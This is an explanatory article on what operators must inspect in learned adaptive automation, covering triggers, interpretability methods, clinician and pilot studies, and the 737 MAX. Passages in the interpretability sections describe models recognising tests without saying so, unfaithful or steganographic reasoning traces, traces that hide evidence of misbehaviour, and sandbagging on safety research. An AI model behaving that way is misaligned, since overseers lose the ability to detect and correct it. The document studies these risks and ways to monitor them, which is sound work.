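# What Human Operators Need to Inspect and Verify in Learned Adaptive Automation

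## Adaptive automation and the decisions it leaves to the operator

Automation is a device or system that carries out all or part of a task. In most automated plants, aircraft and ships, designers decide in advance which tasks the machine does and which the person does, and the division stays fixed. Adaptive automation changes the division during work. For example, software in an air traffic control centre might take over routine tasks as traffic builds up and return them to the controller when it thins out. Researchers took up the idea because fixed automation has well-known side effects. People who only watch a machine lose track of the situation and, over the years, lose the skill to do the work themselves.

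The operator is the person who supervises the system or works with it in real time, such as a pilot, a controller or a reactor operator. Developers build the system, certifiers approve it, and investigators reconstruct what happened after an accident. These groups need to know different things about the system, and the differences matter more when it contains learned components, whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it down as rules. Nobody can read several thousand numerical weights the way an operator reads a procedure, which raises the question of what the operator should be able to see and check, and what somebody else has to check beforehand.

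### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) define adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation in response to a change in the situation. The change can give the machine more or less authority over a task, or move whole tasks between the operator and the machine. They call each arrangement of duties a configuration, and an adaptive system has at least two.

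The main distinction in the field is who starts the change. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, call automation adaptive when the system starts it, adaptable when the human does, and hybrid when either may under set conditions. Usage varies, however, and O'Hara and Higgins call all of it adaptive, counting an operator's command as one trigger among several.

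With adaptable automation, operators must notice that help would be useful and then ask for it, often when they have the least attention to spare, so they sometimes do not ask. People also judge their own workload and performance poorly. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) gives this as a reason to let the system adapt by itself. Adaptive automation removes the effort of asking, but operators must then notice changes they did not request. They are not good at this, and mode confusion (acting on a wrong belief about what the automation is doing) is a well-known result.

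### What sets off a change

Task load is one of the oldest triggers for adaptive automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions when enough other tasks were waiting for the operator. The threshold was one task if the operator was controlling by hand and three if an autopilot had control.

A system can also react to the operator's performance, such as a missed task or accuracy below a set level, or to a plant event such as an emergency shutdown. Inagaki and Sheridan, whose work O'Hara and Higgins review, suggest that operators can accept a machine that steps in when they have failed to act, but may be much more reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing something they want to do.

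Physiological signals are used to estimate states that nobody can observe directly, such as fatigue. Zhou and Liao wanted a hazard alarm for construction sites that would adjust its alert threshold when the person watching was likely to miss hazards. They recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 70 construction workers who judged 120 photographs of building sites as hazardous or safe. They then sorted the workers into three groups by accuracy and trained a classifier to identify a worker's group from the recordings. They prefer performance to workload as a trigger because reducing someone's workload can also reduce their awareness of the situation. However, no alarm changed its threshold during the experiment, and the recordings were analysed only afterwards. Still photographs are also simpler than a live site.

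Automation can also adapt to predicted demand. CODA, a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers, combines traffic, task load and the controller's state. Veyrié and colleagues compute these for the near future as well as the present, so that CODA can help before demand peaks.

Each of these triggers except a plain event needs a threshold. If performance hovers around a badly placed threshold, the division of tasks could flip every few seconds. Physiological measures make this worse because they rise and fall quickly. O'Hara and Higgins advise that a configuration should last long enough not to confuse people, and they see some promise in combining several kinds of trigger. A display of only the new division of tasks doesn't show the operator whether a fault, a traffic forecast or their own pulse caused the change, and the sensible response may differ in each case.

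### Four stages of a task

Automation often takes over only part of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

Boron control in a nuclear plant is an example. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, so adding it slows the chain reaction and diluting it speeds the reaction up. At the first stage, instruments measure the boron concentration. At the second, software compares the reading with what the plant requires and detects whether the water needs more or less boron. At the third, it recommends an action. At the fourth, it operates the equipment that adds or dilutes the boron. NuScale Power, a US reactor designer that O'Hara and Higgins visited in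 2016, planned to automate the first three stages and leave the fourth to the operator, who could accept, modify or reject the recommendation.

An adaptive version could move that line, for example by letting the system act without approval when workload is high. This would change what the operator has to check. When the system only measures, the operator checks whether the reading is right. When it also analyses and recommends, the operator has to check whether the recommendation fits the state of the plant, including anything the software has no data on. When it acts as well, the operator most urgently needs to know whether the action is having the expected effect and how to stop it.

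The stages are better at describing what the machine does than at predicting what people will do. In reply to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they note a frustrating gap between the predictions and real-life observation.

### Three things called "learned"

The word "learned" can refer to a model that developers trained and then froze before use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this "learned AI" and gives the example of ACAS X, the latest standard for the equipment that warns pilots of a collision. Earlier versions were based on scenarios that engineers worked through by hand, while ACAS X uses weighted risk models produced by machine learning. Developers may collect data in service and train a new version, but each version has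 to go through safety assurance again. Between updates, the system therefore treats the same input the same way, and an operator's experience with it stays valid until an update or until operating conditions drift away from those the developers considered.

The rule that decides when to shift tasks can also be learned, as it would be with Zhou and Liao's brain-signal classifier. Even if such a rule is frozen, it poses a separate problem, because an operator could fully understand both configurations and still be unable to predict when the system will switch between them. Such learned triggers are still confined to research. O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive systems of any kind in nuclear plants, and the ones they describe are simpler. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators select manual, semi-automated or automatic operation, and a fixed rule returns control to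 manual if the reactor trips (shuts down in an emergency). Électricité de France built a prototype that let operators choose how far to automate each procedure and ran it on a simulator, but published no empirical evaluation.

The FAA treats models that keep learning in service as a research topic, because they have no fixed version to qualify and may adapt in ways that make them worse. A neural network that trains on a new type of hazard also tends to forget earlier ones, so Zhou and Liao tested two methods of continual learning on their recorded data, but they did not put the result into service.

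EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes AI in aviation as moving from research into practical use, starting with incremental applications. The agency is also taking an incremental approach to its rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for later. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June does include it. A model trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning in service, because developers can freeze it like any other model. Any learned component that pilots meet in certified equipment today is most likely frozen.

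### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who no longer control a process directly become less aware of its state and less practised at running it, so they are badly placed to take over when the automation fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A standard case is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, in turbulence and without warning. The accident report, which O'Hara and Higgins quote, concluded that the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

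Bainbridge had given the reasons a quarter of a century earlier, drawing mainly on process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of harder ones, along with the duty to watch the automation and step in when it goes wrong. Since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, it requires more skill than ordinary running, yet the operator has had less practice than someone who controls the plant every day. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

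Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's argument about checking is the one most relevant to learned systems. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator then cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator would base that assessment on, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's task "impossible". For an operator to monitor the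 decisions in detail, she argues, the computer would have to use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She also mentions a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Bainbridge had in mind computers whose rules an engineer could write out, but a learned component may have no such rules to consult. The FAA gives the example of a large neural network whose thousands of weights perform basic arithmetic and which nobody can trace back to higher-level requirements. If operators could not check explicit rules in time, inspecting the weights would probably not help them more.

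Adaptive automation is partly an attempt to keep people in the loop by giving them work back. O'Hara and Higgins found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The evidence on recognising failures and recovering from them was also favourable, though limited. However, the operator must now keep track of a changing division of tasks. Bainbridge, drawing on early work by Enstrom and Rouse, stressed that operators need to know what work the computer has taken on and how it is doing that work. Without this knowledge, they run into the same trouble as colleagues who have never settled who is responsible for what. Some adaptive designs also hand work back at an inconvenient time. The General Electric reactor returns to manual operation just when conditions become abnormal, the situation Bainbridge described.

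### What the operator decides, and what others need to know

However the tasks are divided, the operator of an adaptive system keeps six decisions. Each calls for its own information.

| Decision | What the operator has to settle | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | Whether to give the system a task now | What the task includes, the limits on the system's authority, the conditions under which it has been shown to work, and how to take the task back |
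| Accept | Whether to follow a recommendation or let an announced change go ahead | The proposed action, the main reason for it, the expected result, and the time left to refuse |
| Watch | Where to direct attention | Who has which task, what the system will do next, expected values beside actual ones, and any doubtful sensor |
| Intervene | Whether to stop or correct an action | How far events have departed from the plan, how soon harm could follow, and what state the process will be in after a stop |
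| Take back | Whether and when to resume the task | The present state of the process, any half-finished actions, and the reason for the return |
| Report | Whether to tell a supervisor, maintenance staff or the developer | The time, the configuration, what the system displayed and did, and what the operator did |

Very little in the right-hand column concerns how a model computes its output. Some of what the operator needs may not be in the model at all. O'Hara and Higgins describe an operator who knows that equipment is about to come back from maintenance, when the automation may not have that information. The model could then compute correctly and still recommend a poor action, which the operator would catch by comparing the action with the state of the plant.

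Developers and certifiers do have to examine more than the output, and they have the time and test equipment to do it. The questions EASA suggests to authorities include how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and how they verified that the model generalises to new cases and withstands disturbance. The FAA adds that failure analysis is difficult because a learned component may have abnormal behaviours that nobody has identified or could identify. It proposes extensive stress testing, first of the component and then of the whole system and aircraft. This testing should plainly be finished before a pilot depends on the system.

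Accident investigators, who work backwards from a harm, need different information from operators. In 2009 a Washington Metrorail train hit a stationary train from behind, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. According to O'Hara and Higgins's summary of the official findings, parasitic oscillation in the modules of one track circuit had produced a spurious signal that mimicked a valid one. The control system therefore stopped detecting the stationary train and kept sending speed commands to the train behind it until the collision. Investigators needed to know about the oscillation to explain the accident and prevent another. It would have meant little to the operator of the moving train, who needed to know, while there was still room to brake, that the system could no longer detect whether the track ahead was clear.

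## Inspecting the model's internal computation

Internal inspection means looking at how a model arrives at its output as well as the output itself. Some methods measure how strongly the output depends on each input, and others measure the activity of units inside the network. People can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this precise with two conditions. The explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how altering the input changes the output, and the alterations must be of a kind that occurred in training. The second condition matters because tests often blank out part of the input. A model trained without blanked inputs may react to the blank itself, in which case the test reveals little about the model's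 ordinary behaviour.

### Feature attribution and heatmaps

Feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs a number for how far that input raised or lowered the output in a single case, compared with a reference case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a model of apartment prices that added $350,000 for every bathroom. Suppose it also adds $1,000 per square foot. The reference apartment has one bathroom and 700 square feet, and the one for sale has three bathrooms and 750 square feet. Bathrooms then account for 2 × $350,000 = $700,000 of the difference in predicted price, and floor area for 50 × $1,000 = $50,000. These add up to the whole difference of $750,000, so this attribution is perfectly faithful.

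The prediction may still be badly wrong. If the apartment has only one bedroom, few buyers will pay an extra $700,000 for a second and third bathroom. The attribution correctly shows how much each feature added to the predicted price, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Someone who knows the market could infer this from the amount attributed to bathrooms, if they stopped to think about it.

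Most learned models do more than add up their inputs, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a model raises an alarm score by 10 points only when pressure and temperature are both high. Returning either one to normal lowers the score by 10, so the two effects add up to 20, although the score rose by only 10. A common method called SHAP deals with this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The second input added contributes all 10 points, and each input is second in half of the orders, so each gets 5. These contributions add up to the correct total, but an operator who reads "pressure 5, temperature 5" might expect the score to fall by 5 if pressure returned to normal, when it would fall by 10.

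Researchers often compare attribution methods by deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes tests that delete input sentences and track the effect on the model's output. CAGE, a method that also follows influence through the text the model has already generated, beat simpler attributions in every test, by 11% on average for factual questions and 16% for mathematics. Such tests can show that one method is better than another without showing that either is good enough to rely on. Deleting sentences can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

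A heatmap is an attribution laid over an image. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Grad-CAM produces a similar heatmap faster, using the sensitivity of the output to activity in a late layer of the network. An operator can read a heatmap within seconds, but it shows only which regions mattered, so the operator has to guess what about them mattered. Heatmaps can also be unstable. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a little background noise in a heart tracing can drastically shift the highlighted segment without changing the prediction.

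### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the complicated model on each, and fits a surrogate to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The user sees the surrogate's coefficients.

Suppose a car's learned model estimates braking distance in metres as the square of the speed in km/h, divided by 200. At 100 km/h the estimate is 50 metres, and near that speed each additional km/h adds about one metre. A linear surrogate made at 100 km/h therefore predicts 50 metres plus one metre for every km/h above 100. At 105 km/h the surrogate gives 55 metres and the original model gives 55.1, but at 50 km/h the surrogate gives zero and the original gives 12.5. The surrogate's coefficients don't show how far from 100 km/h it stays accurate.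 This is a problem for adaptive automation, which operates when conditions are changing.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Developers run the network on examples labelled for some property, such as whether a text describes a test, record the activity of its units, and train the probe to predict the label from that activity. The trained probe then scores each new case almost at once. A high score means the information is present in the network, but the network may not be using it. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Mythos Preview. They looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it,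 then suppressed those signs and studied the effect on behaviour.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need people to choose and label properties in advance. It represents the activity of one layer as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. People then name the features by looking at what activates them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview, and the named features include "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Because people infer these names from examples, a feature may respond to more or less than its name suggests.

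Circuit tracing is meant to show how such features work together. *WASD* (2026) describes two steps. The first builds a replacement model, which approximates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. The second draws a graph for one prompt, with arrows from the input through the active features to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the weight of each arrow as the activation of the source multiplied by its influence on the target, so a feature with activation 2 and influence 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target.

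The graph is at best as faithful as the replacement model, and someone still has to work out what its features mean. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that earlier circuit tracing relied on people to interpret the features ad hoc. Their system groups the features and uses a language model to write and score descriptions. They used it to find groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that drew harmful advice from a small Llama model.

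Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found using arithmetic problems scored 0.92 for faithfulness on arithmetic, where 1 means roughly that the circuit alone performs like the full model. The same circuit scored 0.04 on sentences in which the model had to work out who received something. A circuit found using routine cases could be just as uninformative about the unusual case in which an operator needs help.

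### Written reasoning traces

Many language models write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the only internal evidence that an operator could read without special training. However, the chain of thought is also an output, and it does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a reasoning trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers check for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and seeing whether the trace mentions the hint. A model may also need the extra computation that comes with writing the steps, even though the steps don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering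 the trace and seeing whether performance drops as expected. Finally, a model may hide information in its choice or order of words, in which case replacing the trace with a paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

Traces from the most capable models have recently become less informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a substantial decrease in how well another language model could detect misbehaviour from the trace. Most of the decrease came from shorter traces, some almost empty, that left out or weakened the evidence. On two tests, the problem persisted even in longer traces. The testers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of that change. Astra can also do many more tasks with no trace at all. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated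 text.

Even a faithful trace can be hard to use. In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 people studied traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. In one trace, which answered a school arithmetic question, 65% of the steps were checking and refinement. People who read the raw text misjudged the share of checking by a median of 14.6 percentage points. A structured display that showed the share directly almost eliminated this error but did not significantly reduce the time people took. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and hard to follow, and fell back on web searches and their own knowledge. In the user studies of *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries as more comprehensible than raw traces, but a summary can leave out the important step.

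People are also poor judges of which format helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 participants reasoning traces in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct traces. With the most popular format, which began with an explicit plan, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct traces. The traces in the study had only about four steps each, so the result for plain reasoning may not extend to the long traces that models write for difficult work.

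Studies rarely time people reading internal evidence, so the times below are rough judgements based on the size of each output.

| Method | What the reader gets | Time to read | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input | Seconds for two or three inputs, minutes for dozens | Operators, if the inputs are few and familiar; otherwise developers |
| Heatmap | Colours over an image | Seconds to look at, longer to interpret | Specialists who can compare many cases |
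| Local surrogate | A few coefficients or a rule | Under a minute, plus a check that it still fits | Developers and analysts |
| Probe | One score | Seconds | Developers, who could pass an alarm to the operator |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of named features | Minutes or more | Interpretability researchers |
| Circuit tracing | A graph for one prompt | Probably hours by hand | Interpretability researchers |
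| Reasoning trace | Text | Seconds to many minutes | People who know the task, and automated monitors |

### What happened when people could see the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. Its predictions were the same in all these conditions. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, also included a group that worked without a model.

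People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though following them would have helped. The last apartment in the test was an invented one with three bathrooms and one bedroom, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

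The later experiments suggest that people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting the model's mistakes because the coefficients drew their attention away from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

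The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and a trained operator knows the process far better than they knew Manhattan property. But a neural network contains far more to inspect than eight coefficients.

### Clinicians and heatmaps

In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, half saw only an AI model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and half also saw a heatmap. The model was systematically biased for three of the cases.

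Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Heatmaps thus appeared to reduce the harm by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have helped modestly, but most of the harm remained with them. Medical Xpress (2023) quoted Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means.

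Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured understanding, 25 reported an improvement. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Only two of these found a benefit, and both had been designed to counter uncritical acceptance. In another of the six, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on deliberately misclassified cases.

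The stronger studies in the review also had discouraging results. Among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps during real work, they did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood the displays.

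In a trial with 92 radiologists, hand-designed explanations did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. This suggests that unfaithful heatmaps are only part of the problem.

Explanations in terms that clinicians already use may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, but only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

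### What correct outputs can hide

Internal inspection can still help reveal when a model gives correct answers for a bad reason, such as a marking on the image that happened to accompany the disease in its training data. Ordinary accuracy tests will miss this shortcut if the test data contain the same coincidence. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* reports tests on brain images with known biases. The heatmaps highlighted both the disease and the region associated with the bias in every scenario, and the highlighting faded when the researchers reduced the bias.

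Those researchers averaged maps over many cases, had an unbiased model for comparison, and knew which region to examine. A clinician has only one map from one patient, so the same kind of display can be close to useless at the bedside even when it is informative in the laboratory.

Inspecting a model's internal computation can also reveal hidden dependencies. A model that advises plant operators could give good advice for years while relying almost entirely on one sensor. Attributions collected over thousands of cases would reveal this reliance before the sensor failed.

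The case for inspecting internal computation is strongest for hidden goals. OpenAI expects that, for many kinds of severe misbehaviour, a monitor could recognise the destructive action without seeing any reasoning. But if a model deliberately underperforms on safety research, its work may look just like that of a model that lacks the ability. A reasoning trace or internal activity might show why the work was poor. OpenAI has an automated monitor read Astra's traces and actions whenever the model uses tools, and people are not expected to read them in bulk. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) also concludes that auditing will need techniques beyond the chain of thought, and the company is investigating monitors that read internal activations.

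### Inspecting in advance and passing on a warning

An operator who has only seconds to accept or stop an action is poorly placed to inspect the model's internal computation. Reading a display of that computation takes attention away from the process, just as the coefficients took attention away from the apartment. Interpreting the display takes training that few operators have, and even when read perfectly, it describes only the model, not the plant.

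The best argument for giving operators access to the model's internal computation anyway is that advance inspection covers only the cases somebody thought of, and operators may be the only people present when something new happens. An experienced operator might notice in an attribution that the model is relying on a sensor everyone in the control room knows is faulty. However, the operator needs only the sensor's name to notice this.

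This suggests dividing the work between specialists and users, much as EASA's guidance separates the explanations that developers need from those that operators need. A specialist who sees the $350,000 coefficient can work out that the model will overprice apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and can give the user that warning instead of the coefficient. The user can recognise such an apartment without knowing anything about regression, and can infer from the warning what to do. The note in the fourth apartment experiment was even simpler, since it only pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

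A probe could also run in the background during operation and alert the operator when its score crosses a threshold, but when faults are rare, most of these alerts may be false. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, a real fault occurs once in 100 days, and the probe gives a false alarm on 1% of sound decisions. The operator would receive about 1,000 false alarms for every real fault. Unless the operator can check each alert quickly, it might be better to send them to a specialist who can investigate.

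Warnings also go out of date, because an update to the model can remove the flaw or introduce another. Specialists cannot warn about a flaw that their inspection missed, so operators still need evidence from outside the model, such as the measured effect of its last action.

### Models simple enough to read

Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model that people can read directly. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends this where feasible, for example with models that first detect signs a doctor would recognise and then base the diagnosis on them.

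Researchers have made progress in interpreting language models, but they still cannot reliably interpret most of the weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes small models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In two of these models, roughly 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had an interpretation that held up on new text, compared with about 1% in an ordinary dense model.

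A readable model can also become hard to follow after only a few more inputs are added. In the apartment experiments, people could predict a model with two visible inputs fairly well. With eight visible inputs, they did worse than with any other version, including the black boxes, even though the model still used only multiplication and addition.

The rule that decides when adaptive automation shifts tasks is a good candidate for a readable model. CODA, the air traffic prototype, uses a decision tree. If a rule depends on two quantities that the operator already watches, such as the number of aircraft and the number of waiting tasks, the operator can see a change coming and prepare for it. That is valuable even though being able to predict a model didn't help people catch the overpriced apartment. The operator would still have to check whether the aircraft count is right.

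## Showing what the system intends to do next

Most automation is too complicated for operators to predict by themselves, so they need a display of the system's intent, meaning its goal, its current plan and what it will do next. For example, if an autopilot's present settings will make it level off at 5,000 feet, then leveling off there is its intent, although the word doesn't imply that the machine wants anything.

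### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from the "glass cockpit" airliners of the 1980s, in which screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could fly most of a route by itself. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote a finding by Wiener that pilots commonly asked what this automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

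The questions were hard to answer because the system had many modes. In one mode it held a vertical speed the pilot had dialled in, and in another it followed a descent path it had calculated itself. It could also change mode without a command. If the pilot asked for too steep a climb, for example, the system switched modes to keep the airspeed safe, and the rate of climb could change sharply. A pilot who missed the switch would go on acting as if the old mode were active, which is a typical case of mode confusion.

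Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The largest group of problems concerned the automatic control of climb and descent. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not visualise the path the computer had calculated, and so could not always anticipate or understand what it did. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded.

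One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000, and they did not enter the new altitude in the computer. At the displayed point for starting the descent, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

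The researchers also watched ten crews in training for the same aircraft. The crews soon learned the "recipes" for routine tasks, but even in the last sessions many pilots did not fully understand how the modes worked together.

Sarter and Woods then put 20 airline pilots, 14 of whom had flown the type in service, through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They built the scenario around the problems pilots had reported. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Before take-off, the researchers asked how the pilots would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, this device pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step.

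Late in the flight, the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the instrument. The main sign of the failure was that two symbols had disappeared from the instrument. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a symbol may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

Only 15% of the pilots replied to the survey, so it cannot show how common these surprises were. The experiment is stronger because every pilot faced the same events, although for the abandoned take-off they only described what they would do. It also revealed gaps in pilots' knowledge that a survey would miss. After the flight, one pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." The information pilots needed was spread over several cockpit displays and computer pages, so they had to put it together themselves, often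 during a busy climb or descent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can hardly ask what a function will do next if they do not know it exists. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. During development, Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate repeatedly.

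Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots already had a memorised procedure. In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same function pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS.

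The failure to disclose MCAS was serious, but a description alone might not have been enough. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they saw the stabiliser moving, cut the power to its motor and landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots needed to know how far and how often MCAS could move the stabiliser, and how soon they had to stop it.

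Engineers wrote MCAS's rule by hand and could have explained it to pilots in a few sentences. Developers of a learned component may be unable to say exactly when it will act, but they can still disclose that it exists, which sensors it uses, what it can move and how to switch it off. They can also limit its authority from outside the model. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts once per event and cannot command more than the pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. Engineers could put similar limits around a neural network, and pilots could learn those limits without knowing anything about the network's weights.

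### The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model

The best-known scheme for deciding what to display came from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) starts from Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model lists what a display should provide to support each of these. The list is close to the three questions that pilots asked.

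*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The example below uses this robot, but the figures are invented.

- **Level 1: what the robot is doing.** The display shows the robot's position, its battery at 70%, its goal of reaching a rally point, and what it takes the soldiers around it to be doing. If it shows the squad as resting when they are under fire, they can see that the robot has misread the situation.
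- **Level 2: why it is doing this.** An icon shows that saving battery is the main reason for the current route. A soldier who knows that there is a charger at the rally point can see that this reason no longer matters.
- **Level 3: what it expects to happen.** The robot will arrive in 25 minutes with 40% of its battery left. If the squad has to move on in 15 minutes, the plan is too slow, whatever the reason for it. The display can also show how uncertain the forecast is.

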